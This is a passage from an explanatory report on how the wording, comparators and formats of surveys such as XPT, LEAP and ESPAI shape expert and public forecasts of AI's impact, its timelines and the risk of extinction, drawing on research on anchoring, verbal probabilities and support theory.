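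The tournament's forecasts give some support to the employee. Superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and AI experts put it at 0.02%. Both groups were evidently willing to write small percentages when they thought a risk was small. Individual superforecasters' answers for 2100 differed by a factor of up to 100 billion, and some wrote zero. People who had just entered 0.0001% for 2030 could probably have expressed a small probability for 2100 too.

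That deals with rounding, but not with the influence of examples. An expert who arrives at 3% by looking at what other experts have said is also relying on a comparison, and might give a different answer after reading about lightning and newborn presidents. In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. People who study catastrophic risk would probably change their answers least, and the AI researchers who fill in large surveys such as ESPAI would probably change theirs more.

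### Words in place of numbers

A survey could replace the small numbers that people handle so badly with phrases such as "very unlikely", but such phrases have often been misunderstood, even by professionals. Friedman, Baker and colleagues give the example of the American plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, which their report to President Kennedy called "a fair chance". David Gray, the officer behind the phrase, meant that the odds were not too good, but Kennedy thought it meant they were favourable.

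American intelligence agencies now have an official list that assigns numerical ranges to phrases, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether such a list works. They showed 924 people eight statements from intelligence reports, including one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, a person who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% scored 53%, because the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together.

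People who saw only the words scored 32% on average. People who saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", scored 66%. Two other groups, who had to click a link or move the mouse over the phrase to see the ranges, did not do substantially better than people without a guide. Many probably never looked. In earlier research that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened a linked table only one time in eight. People agreed least with the official meaning of "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", and a survey about rare disasters would need both phrases.

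In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that participants' interpretations of probabilities were closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw only words. Numbers also helped them distinguish low probabilities from high ones.

Both experiments studied people reading probabilities, but survey respondents, who have to state them, face the same difficulty in reverse. Phrases are also too coarse for measuring beliefs about extinction. The official American list has only one phrase, "almost no chance", for everything below 5%. A person who gave AI-caused extinction a 2% chance on the first XPT form and a 1 in 30 million chance on the second would tick that box both times, so their answers would look stable despite a 600,000-fold change.

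### What happens when researchers know the right answer

Nobody knows which of the XPT survey's medians is closer to the truth, but for hazards with known rates, researchers can compare each format's answers with those rates.

*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) compared five common formats: two rating scales, a line on which people mark a position, and two that ask for a number. Participants learned how likely an event was, either by watching single cases one after another or from a *pictograph*, a picture that shows all the cases at once, and then stated the probability. Answers in the numeric formats generally rose and fell most closely with the true probabilities and were nearest to them. The severity of the event did not affect the quality of the answers, which is mildly reassuring for questions about disasters.

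People who saw pictographs did better in every format, so some of the error that seems to come from the scale arises earlier, when people take in the information. This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about extreme risks. Someone shown one case at a time would have to watch millions to see a one-in-a-million event, and no one has observed any civilizations this way.

Drawing can help with more ordinary quantities. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) compared standard questions with a graphical method in which people show how they think outcomes are spread. The graphical answers were more accurate on ten measures, even after the researchers had cleaned up the standard answers to give them the best chance. They also seemed less sensitive to irrelevant details of presentation. This is the advantage that matters most for questions about extinction, but a picture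 built from 100 markers cannot show anything less likely than 1%.

Showing people comparison risks has had mixed results. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, the comparisons spread answers over a wider range and made people less likely to grossly overestimate rare events. They had less effect on answers about more common hazards. But people's numbers did not agree more closely with the ratings they gave on other scales, as they should have if the comparisons had helped people report a definite belief more faithfully.

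Karger demonstrated the technique on Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying by lightning is around 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. According to Karger, the true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison with lightning helped because Rodriguez already knew something relevant about the two risks and lacked only a reference number. Here it raised an estimate that was too low, whereas the examples in the XPT survey accompanied an enormous fall in estimates.

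A single demonstration doesn't show that comparisons help on average, and Karger said nobody knew whether they do. The institute's post about its plans after the tournament, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, lists better methods for obtaining low-probability forecasts among five research priorities. By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment comparing such methods. The first few hundred participants forecast unlikely events more accurately with some methods than with others, but Karger cautioned that the result might not hold up.

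Surveys could try other methods in the meantime. One is to ask in steps: is the chance between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower still? Respondents would then choose an exact number within that range. This would let them give answers between 0% and 1% without the survey mentioning lightning, although the XPT follow-up suggests that some people would go straight to the lowest range no matter how many there were. Another method is to show people what their answers imply. A survey could tell someone who put AI-caused extinction at 5% that this is five times the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100), then let them decide whether to change their answer.

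### From lightning to extinction

If the Atanasov experiment or a later one finds the best way to ask about lightning, researchers will be tempted to use it in surveys about AI. Karger sees a similarity between the two cases. Before looking anything up, most people know neither the risk from lightning nor the risk from AI, and the same confusion about small numbers affects both answers. But last year's records show the death rate from lightning, and there is no such rate for extinction. Karger called the leap between the two very hard to understand, and suggested studying cases in between, such as the chance that a random person will die from lightning 50 years from now. Today's death rate would help people estimate that chance, but new technology could change the rate by then.

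The greatest difficulty is knowing whether a method makes answers more accurate. People tend to overestimate rare hazards, so almost any method that lowers their estimates will improve them. The same method would make estimates worse if the event were not rare, and the survey is meant to measure how likely extinction is this century. If the true chance were 10%, the median from the XPT's first form would have been half the truth, and the median from its second form would have been 1.5 million times too small. A list of known probabilities can also influence answers. Someone who reads the odds of a lightning strike and of a newborn becoming president just before a question about extinction could reasonably conclude that the researchers think extinction is similarly unlikely.

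People may also reason differently about lightning strikes and the danger from AI. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they see an event as knowable in principle, and less extreme ones when they see it as a matter of chance. Most people would see a lightning strike as a matter of chance. Some people think a good enough expert could work out the danger from AI by understanding the technology, while others think it depends on accidents and politics. The first group should give more extreme probabilities than the second, even when both have read the same evidence. A question format that corrects errors about lightning would not remove this difference.

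Forecasters' past records cannot show which answers about extinction to trust. A researcher would need millions of a person's one-in-a-million forecasts to check whether they come true one time in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and beliefs about existential risk.

None of this makes 1 in 15 million more believable than 5%. A person who made 15 million separate claims with that much confidence should expect to be wrong about once, and few of the college graduates surveyed can have had grounds for such certainty about the next eight decades. But 5% is no more likely to be what they thought beforehand, because the answer changed as soon as the form changed.

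Karger advises people who use such forecasts in a calculation to try both a low and a high one, such as 0.3% and 3%, and see whether the conclusion changes. This is a sensible test for differences between groups of forecasters. If they used the public's two medians instead, nearly every conclusion that depends on the size of the risk would change.

Comparisons between risks may be more stable than estimates of each risk's size. On the percentage form, the median for extinction caused by AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause. On the "1 in X" form it was 50%. These shares are rough because the two medians can come from different people, but they changed little even though the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000 and the median for any cause by 750,000. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how much of the danger comes from AI, but almost no steady sense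 of how large the danger is. A survey that asked people to rank risks, or to say how many times likelier one is than another, would rely on their steadier judgments. Its results could help a government divide a budget among several dangers, but not decide how large the budget should be.

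## What happens when AI is compared with past technologies?

Surveys also rely on people's ability to compare when they ask whether AI will matter more than electricity did, or when they show people this year's figure before asking for the next decade's. In both cases the researcher supplies a *comparator*, a known event, risk or past technology for respondents to compare against. A comparator gives people a starting point for judging an unprecedented event, but their answers may stay too close to that starting point.

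### How a starting point pulls on an answer

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The number obviously had nothing to do with Africa, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce its effect.

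Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment: people start from the number in front of them, move towards a more plausible one and stop too soon. In another experiment, they gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in rising order gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result, but not by enough.

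Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later argued that anchors work through selective recall. In their view, someone who considers whether the answer might be 65 looks for reasons why it could be, and still has those reasons in mind when making their own estimate. In one of their experiments, people who had considered whether Germany's average yearly temperature was above or below 20°C were then quicker to recognise summer words such as "beach", while people who had considered 5°C were quicker to recognise winter words.

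Both accounts can apply to surveys about AI. Insufficient adjustment fits questions that display a current figure, because respondents can start from it and move up or down, while selective recall fits questions that name a past technology. Someone asked whether AI will be as important as electricity will probably think first of similarities, such as their uses in every industry, and later, if at all, of differences.

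Unlike the random number from a wheel in an anchoring experiment, the comparison in a survey usually gives respondents real information. A person might expect AI to assist with 40% of work hours in 2030, then lower the forecast to 20% after learning that the current share is 2%. That change could be anchoring or a sensible response to a fact they hadn't known.

### The Technological Richter Scale

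In *On the Edge* (2024), the statistician Nate Silver proposed a scale for the importance of technologies, modeled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the relevant passages. As with earthquakes, each level of Silver's scale is ten times as powerful as the one below and about a tenth as common. For real earthquakes, the tenfold increase is in ground movement, and the energy released rises about 32 times. Silver doesn't define a comparable quantity for technologies. His lowest level is an idea like a half-formed thought in the shower.

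In LEAP's first survey, conducted in the summer of 2025, respondents gave the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" would reach each of the top six levels by the end of 2040.

| Level | Name | LEAP's description | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | Commercially successful and important in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Disruptive in its field, with some ripple effects beyond it | VCR |
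| 7 | Technology of the decade | Measurably impacts daily lives | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Broadly disruptive in society | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Altering the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | Alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

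*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls its question comparing AI with past technologies "inherently subjective". The forecasts will never be scored for accuracy, and the organisers instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

In 2025 the experts gave an average probability of 32% to Level 9 or higher, and the public gave 22%. Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer who summarised the results on his blog, reports that experts gave 63% to Level 8 or higher and the public gave 43%. The organisers asked again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts then gave average probabilities of 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave similar averages of 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

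The institute also compared the answers of people who took part both times, so that changes in the panel's membership would not be mistaken for changes in opinion. It calculated each person's average level, weighted by the probabilities they gave.

| | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

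Individual estimates changed much more than these averages. About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, although each level is supposed to represent a tenfold difference in impact. Some participants must have learned something in nine months. But AI was advancing quickly at the time, so it is odd that so many lowered their estimates this far, and some probably worked out their answer from scratch each time.

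### What does an average level mean?

To calculate a mean level, the institute has to treat the level numbers as quantities, but they aren't quantities if the scale only puts technologies in order. Renumbering Level 10 as Level 12 would keep the same order but raise the experts' 2026 average by 0.22, because they gave that level an 11% chance. That is slightly more than the average rose in nine months.

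LEAP described the scale to respondents as "roughly logarithmic", which gives the numbers more meaning but creates another problem. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, averaging the levels amounts to taking the *geometric mean* of the impacts, which gives very large outcomes much less weight than an ordinary average does. A mean level of 8.06 then suggests that AI will be slightly more important than electricity.

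An ordinary average of impact gives a very different result. Let the impact of a Level 8 technology, such as electricity, be 1, so that Level 9 is 10 and Level 10 is 100. The experts' probabilities for 2026 then give an expected impact of 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or 13.75, and the lower levels add almost nothing. This is about 14 times the impact of electricity, or just above Level 9, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11% chance of Level 10. A government that reads "8.06" might prepare for a technology as important as electricity, while one that cares about expected impact would concentrate on Level 10, which experts consider unlikely.

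Neither calculation is reliable, because nobody has measured whether agriculture mattered ten times as much as automobiles. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results that depend only on the order of the levels. Experts' probability of Level 8 or higher rose from 63% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, though the two groups of experts were not identical. Among the superforecasters who answered both times, the level most often rated most likely rose from "decade" to "century". The upward trend therefore doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, but its size does.

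### How important was electricity?

The examples mainly define the levels, since phrases such as "broadly disruptive" could describe many technologies. Respondents therefore have to judge past technologies before they can rate AI, and people judge those technologies differently. The blogger thezvi objects to several of Silver's placements, including his decision to put blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, above the microwave oven. When he polled his followers, electricity easily beat both the automobile and the internet, though Silver places all three at Level 8. If electricity was ten times as important as the car, the two belong on different levels. A respondent who compares AI with cars is much more likely to put it at Level 8 than one who compares it with electricity.

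LEAP's respondents also disagreed about what level AI had already reached. According to Murphy and colleagues, people who gave low forecasts often placed the AI of 2025 at Level 5 or 6 and saw it as an extension of the internet. Many who gave high forecasts thought it had reached Level 7, and some argued for Level 8 in advanced economies. These placements span three levels, or a factor of a thousand if the scale is taken literally. The respondents may have disagreed partly about how widely people use AI, but some of the difference must come from how they read the scale.

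A survey could measure how differently people use the scale by asking everyone to place a few familiar technologies on it, such as penicillin, the smartphone and the shipping container, before asking about AI. If one person places all three a level higher than another person does, the researcher can allow for that when comparing their answers about AI.

The comparison is also difficult because people judge electricity by more than a century of effects, while LEAP asked about AI's impact by 2040. Electricity would have scored far lower fifteen years after the first public power stations opened in 1882. One respondent made a similar point about the internet, which took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Someone who expects AI to follow this path might put it at Level 7 by 2040 and Level 9 by 2100. Someone else might ignore the date and rate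 AI's eventual importance, and researchers could not tell this from the results.

The word "net" is also ambiguous. Silver puts nuclear weapons at Level 9 because they could destroy humanity, and says that AI taking control from humans would be a 10. LEAP's list contains neither example. A respondent who expects enormous benefits and enormous harms could reasonably choose a high level because the changes are large, or a low one because the benefits and harms cancel out. At best, the answers measure how much change people expect, not whether they expect it to be good.

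### Using researchers' own past

Some surveys base the comparison on progress respondents have seen in their own careers. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI experts how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose subfield was analogical reasoning, told him 5%, according to a list kept by AI Impacts. At that pace, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years.

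ESPAI has included a more formal version since 2016. It asks researchers which area of AI they have worked in longest, for how long, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area has covered in that time. The analyst divides the years worked by the fraction to get the total time, then subtracts the years worked to get the time remaining. If someone has worked for 10 years and thinks the area has covered a quarter of the distance, the total is 40 years and 30 remain.

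In 2023 the median result was 19 years. Grace and colleagues note that this is close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about a 50% chance of HLMI. It is far from the 93 years for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) reports an extrapolated median date of 2056, the same as the median direct answer for HLMI.

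This is weaker independent support for the earlier date than it seems. A researcher who says that a field has covered a quarter of the distance must have some idea of how much remains, which is most of what the direct question asks. A person who thinks that human-level AI is near will naturally report a larger fraction. The two questions also have different targets, because extrapolation estimates when a typical area will reach human level, while HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest area.

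The estimate is also very sensitive to the fraction. If the researcher with 10 years' experience says 10% instead of 25%, the remaining time triples from 30 years to 90. Few people can remember the state of their field a decade ago well enough to tell 10% from 25%.

The calculation also assumes that progress will continue at its past average speed, although 60% of respondents in 2023 said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Suppose the same researcher's area covered 5% of the distance in the first five years and 20% in the next five. At the recent speed, the remaining 75% would take about 19 years instead of 30.

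Forecasts based on the progress researchers have seen in their field give much later dates for those with longer careers. In the 2016 data, AI Impacts found a median of 24 years, counted from 2020, for researchers with less than 10 years in their field, 86 years for those with 10 or more, and 142 years for the eight people with at least 20. Hanson's informal survey of about 15 experts, all asked about a twenty-year period, gave 372 years. The forecast depends heavily on the period the respondent worked through. A researcher who joined the field around 2012 has mostly seen the rapid progress of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, while an older colleague's average includes slower decades. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

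### Starting from the current figure

Most LEAP questions give respondents a current or recent figure, which forecasters call a *baseline*. For a question on work, respondents saw that generative AI assisted with about 2% of working hours in the United States. The median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A new version of the study that supplied the baseline then gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used its midpoint, 4.1%, in their report. They therefore describe the forecast as more than a fourfold increase, although it was a ninefold increase from the figure respondents saw.

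Nobody knows what the experts would have said if they had seen 4.1%. Experts who think in multiples might have kept the ninefold increase and said 37%. Those who think in percentage points might have added the same 16 points and said about 20%. Those who already had a firm idea of how common AI will be in offices by 2030 would have stayed at 18%. The first answer is about twice the last, and the forecasts cannot show which kind of reasoning was most common.

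Respondents who see a baseline figure do not always forecast close to it. The baseline for self-driving cars was 0.27% of ride-hailing trips, and the median expert forecast 20% by 2030. For white-collar jobs, respondents saw a figure of 1.61% growth in a single year, but the median expert forecast only 2% in total from January 2025 to December 2030. Even so, seeing the baselines might have pulled these forecasts closer to them.

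Baselines can also contain mistakes. In LEAP's table of blue-collar jobs, the total for 2024 was the one for white-collar jobs. That total implied growth of 11% in a year, while the line underneath gave the correct rate of 2.67%. Respondents who noticed would have had to guess which growth rate to trust.

To measure the effect of baselines, researchers would have to assign different ones at random. No published experiment seems to do this for questions about AI, whether the baselines are past technologies or something else. The nearest test in ESPAI was in 2023, when half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI. Grace and colleagues found that it made no difference. But the example helped explain a term rather than set a standard of size, so the result is little evidence of how comparing AI with electricity or the wheel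 affects answers.

LEAP could run the missing experiment cheaply. One group could see the current Technological Richter Scale, a second the level names without examples, and a third different examples, such as the internet at Level 8 and nuclear weapons at Level 9. For the question about working hours, the groups could see a baseline of 2%, a baseline of 4.1% or no baseline. If the answers barely differed, the current results would deserve much more trust.

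### Which past?

The best argument for comparators is that they encourage an *outside view*, a judgment based on what happened in similar cases. People who take an *inside view* reason from the details of the case at hand, and can easily forget how often similar hopes have failed or how regularly a trend has continued. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of AI's hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Its author guesses, from a few dozen written explanations, that this was partly because people thought about how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend in scores.

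Silver's level names also imply an outside view, an estimate based only on how often such technologies appear. If a technology of the millennium appears once in a thousand years, the chance that one will appear in a given 15-year period is about 1.5%. The experts' 35% for Level 9 or higher by 2040 is more than twenty times as high. They could still be right, because people already know a good deal about AI that sets it apart from a random invention, but their estimate relies heavily on that knowledge.

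An outside view can also rest on the wrong cases. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems chosen in 2000. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030. Many people who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Murphy and colleagues report that people who gave high forecasts mostly ignored this record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. Many of them cited AI's recent progress, such as its gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems. People who gave low forecasts tended to see these as a different kind of challenge. One mathematician noted that a gifted school student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while someone can spend a whole career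 on a Millennium problem without solving it.

Both groups drew on history but disagreed about which past cases AI resembled. Forecasters call such a set of comparable cases a *reference class*. The choice of reference class also divided respondents to the question about AI's impact. Those who gave low forecasts cited computers and the integrated circuit, which took decades to change daily life. Those who gave high forecasts argued that AI is unlike any earlier technology because it adds to intelligence itself and could improve its own design.

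Forecasts from formal models also depend on the choice of comparison. Grace and colleagues list median dates for human-level or transformative AI from several models built by other researchers. A model based on the amount of computation in biological brains and evolution gives 2052. One that treats AI research as a long series of attempts that have not yet succeeded gives a date after 2100, and one based on the number of insights AI still needs gives a date after 3000.

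*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends bringing historians of technology, among others, into AI forecasting to challenge shared assumptions. Historians could help determine how much changed because of electricity, and how quickly. Whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity depends on what AI will be able to do.

A survey that compares AI only with past technologies partly assumes that AI won't break with history. LEAP leaves some room for a break by including Level 10, but its regular steps may still suggest that the levels in between are natural stopping points. thezvi thinks that an AI capable of reaching Level 9 would probably reach Level 10 soon afterwards, and finds it hard to imagine one without the other. On his view, most of the probability above Level 8 should be at Level 10. The experts' averages instead fall smoothly, from 35% to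 24% to 11%. This may reflect what they believe, or how people tend to spread probability across a row of evenly numbered boxes.

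## How much depends on how the outcome is described?

Someone who places AI at Level 8 of the Technological Richter Scale has to decide what "broadly disruptive" means. Every forecasting question leaves some interpretation to respondents, who judge the event as described and may picture only part of it. The largest known effect of an outcome's description among AI researchers comes from ESPAI, where asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the expected date of complete automation by about 70 years.

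### Every task or every occupation

HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For full automation of labour (FAOL), Grace and colleagues first tell respondents that an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They then define FAOL as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. The instructions about jury service and feasibility are the same as for HLMI.

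| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The ratio between the waiting times is more regular. In 2023, the wait for a 50% chance was 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL, almost four times as long. The wait for a 10% chance was 4 years for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, a similar ratio, and both ratios were also close to four in 2022. Asking for probabilities instead of dates has a smaller effect, doubling the wait.

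Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Read literally, the definitions even make FAOL slightly easier, because some tasks belong to no occupation and FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job.

In the comments under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post about LEAP, a co-author of LEAP's report wrote that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. A nurse, for example, takes blood, calms relatives and decides what to postpone when the ward is short of staff. A machine might do each of these well when someone sets it up to, and still be unable to run a shift. But choosing and combining tasks is also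 a task, and HLMI covers every task. So the co-author may well be right about what respondents pictured when they read "task", but that doesn't make the definitions differ.

The two questions also differed in ways unrelated to these words. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who answered the FAOL question had to allow for wars and collapses, which should make their dates later.

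A rough calculation suggests that this assumption accounts for only a small part of the gap. Among people asked in 2023 for dates, the typical answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Suppose someone who gave these answers also sees a 20% chance that a disaster will end AI research before HLMI arrives. Without the assumption, their chance of HLMI would reach 50% only when their original answer reached 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. On a straight line between the typical answers, that happens after about 29 years instead of 20, but the typical 50% date for all occupations was 70 years away. The assumption matters even less for the 10% dates, which were 5 years away for HLMI and 40 for all occupations.

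The questions asked before the FAOL question are a more promising explanation. Respondents first predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to go, and dated that too. In 2023 the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). After giving a date for one of the last jobs, respondents could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI question also covers the hardest tasks, but nothing prompts respondents to think of them.

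People tend to overestimate the chance that everything on a list will happen. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper describes an anchoring experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble replaced each time. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. They seem to have started from the 90% and adjusted too little. Similarly, a researcher who expects machines to master a typical task by 2040 may start from that date when asked about every task, and give a date only slightly later.

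On this account, the FAOL dates are closer to what researchers would say about complete automation after some thought, and the HLMI dates are too early. But the questions before FAOL could also have made its dates too late, by focusing people on a single occupation that seems hard to automate, and on the reasons why. Survey designers could test this by asking some people to name the hardest task before the HLMI question, and asking others the FAOL question with nothing before it. In the published comparisons, the earlier questions have come before FAOL, so nobody knows how much of the gap is due to the words "tasks" and "occupations".

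The choice of description can also change the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022 the even-chance date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the one for FAOL moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so chance may explain some of this. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, but the changes were nearly equal in proportion, with the wait falling by 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL.

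### Three questions about extinction

ESPAI also varies its description of the worst outcome. Each respondent gets one of three questions at random, all listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The first asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the first.

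| Version, 2023 | People who answered | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

People gave higher probabilities to the second version than to the first, even though the second describes a narrower event and so cannot be more probable. If people lose control of advanced AI and it destroys them, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so every case that fits the second version also fits the first. The first also covers other cases, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone.

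The medians make this difference look larger than it is. Most people answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share who gave 10% or more changed by only four percentage points. With samples of this size, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect. The main reason to take the difference seriously is that the medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%, although each was based on only about 150 answers.

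The well-known *conjunction error*, in which people rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone, would also produce the pattern. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the countries could also suspend relations for reasons unrelated to Poland. An invasion makes the suspension easy to imagine, and the forecasters apparently judged the scenario by how plausible it felt.

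Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in 1994 called *support theory*. It says that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for the alternative. The important assumption is that a more detailed description of the same event usually gains support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked. Psychologists call this *unpacking*. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated that 58% of American deaths were due to natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

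Under this formula, a small change in support can move an answer about extinction. If "AI advances cause extinction" has a support of 1 and "they don't" has a support of 19, the judged probability is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If a mention of losing control doubles the support for extinction, the probability becomes 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5%. Support theory also fits the contrast between the second and third versions. Both narrow the event, but the second mentions loss of control, a familiar story that supplies a cause. The third adds "within the next 100 years", which removes cases without supplying a cause, and the share of people who gave 10% or more fell to 41%, as it should for a narrower event.

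Support theory would explain another oddity in the same survey. Before the extinction questions, everyone divided 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 38% of people gave the worst category 10% or more, compared with 47% for the first extinction question. One would expect the reverse, because the category includes bad outcomes other than extinction, and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, which ought to raise the risk. But this question also lists the good and neutral outcomes one by one, so they gain support at the expense of the worst one. The extinction questions leave the alternative to extinction unstated.

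Neither pattern proves that unpacking is responsible. Some respondents may have read "AI advances causing" extinction as something the technology does directly, and "inability to control" as a broader failure of governments and companies. For them, the second event wouldn't be narrower than the first. In a stricter test, researchers would ask one group for the total risk and another for the separate risks from loss of control, deliberate misuse, accidents and everything else, then check whether the separate risks add up to more than the total, as support theory predicts.

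AI Impacts defends its headline result by reasoning that a broad event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. If some people put the risk at 5% within 100 years and others put the risk from one kind of cause at 5%, it argues, the group as a whole must think the risk from all causes over all time is at least 5%. This is valid if people's answers are consistent. But by the same reasoning, the median of 10% for loss of control implies at least 10% for the broader question, and the median answer to that question was 5%. The typical AI researcher reports a risk of about 5% or more under all four wordings, but inferring a minimum for a broad question from answers to a narrow one is less reliable, because respondents evidently don't make that inference themselves.

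### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

All three wordings combine extinction with "severe disempowerment", which could mean that people survive but have no say in what happens to them. AI Impacts combined the two to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people survived. The distinction hardly matters for many decisions, but journalists tend to shorten the result to "a 5% chance of extinction", which the answers can't support. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a 9% chance would answer 10%, and so would one who thinks extinction has a 9% chance and permanent disempowerment a 1% chance. AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction makes up a small share of the combined probability, since some respondents wrote about other dangers in the comment boxes.

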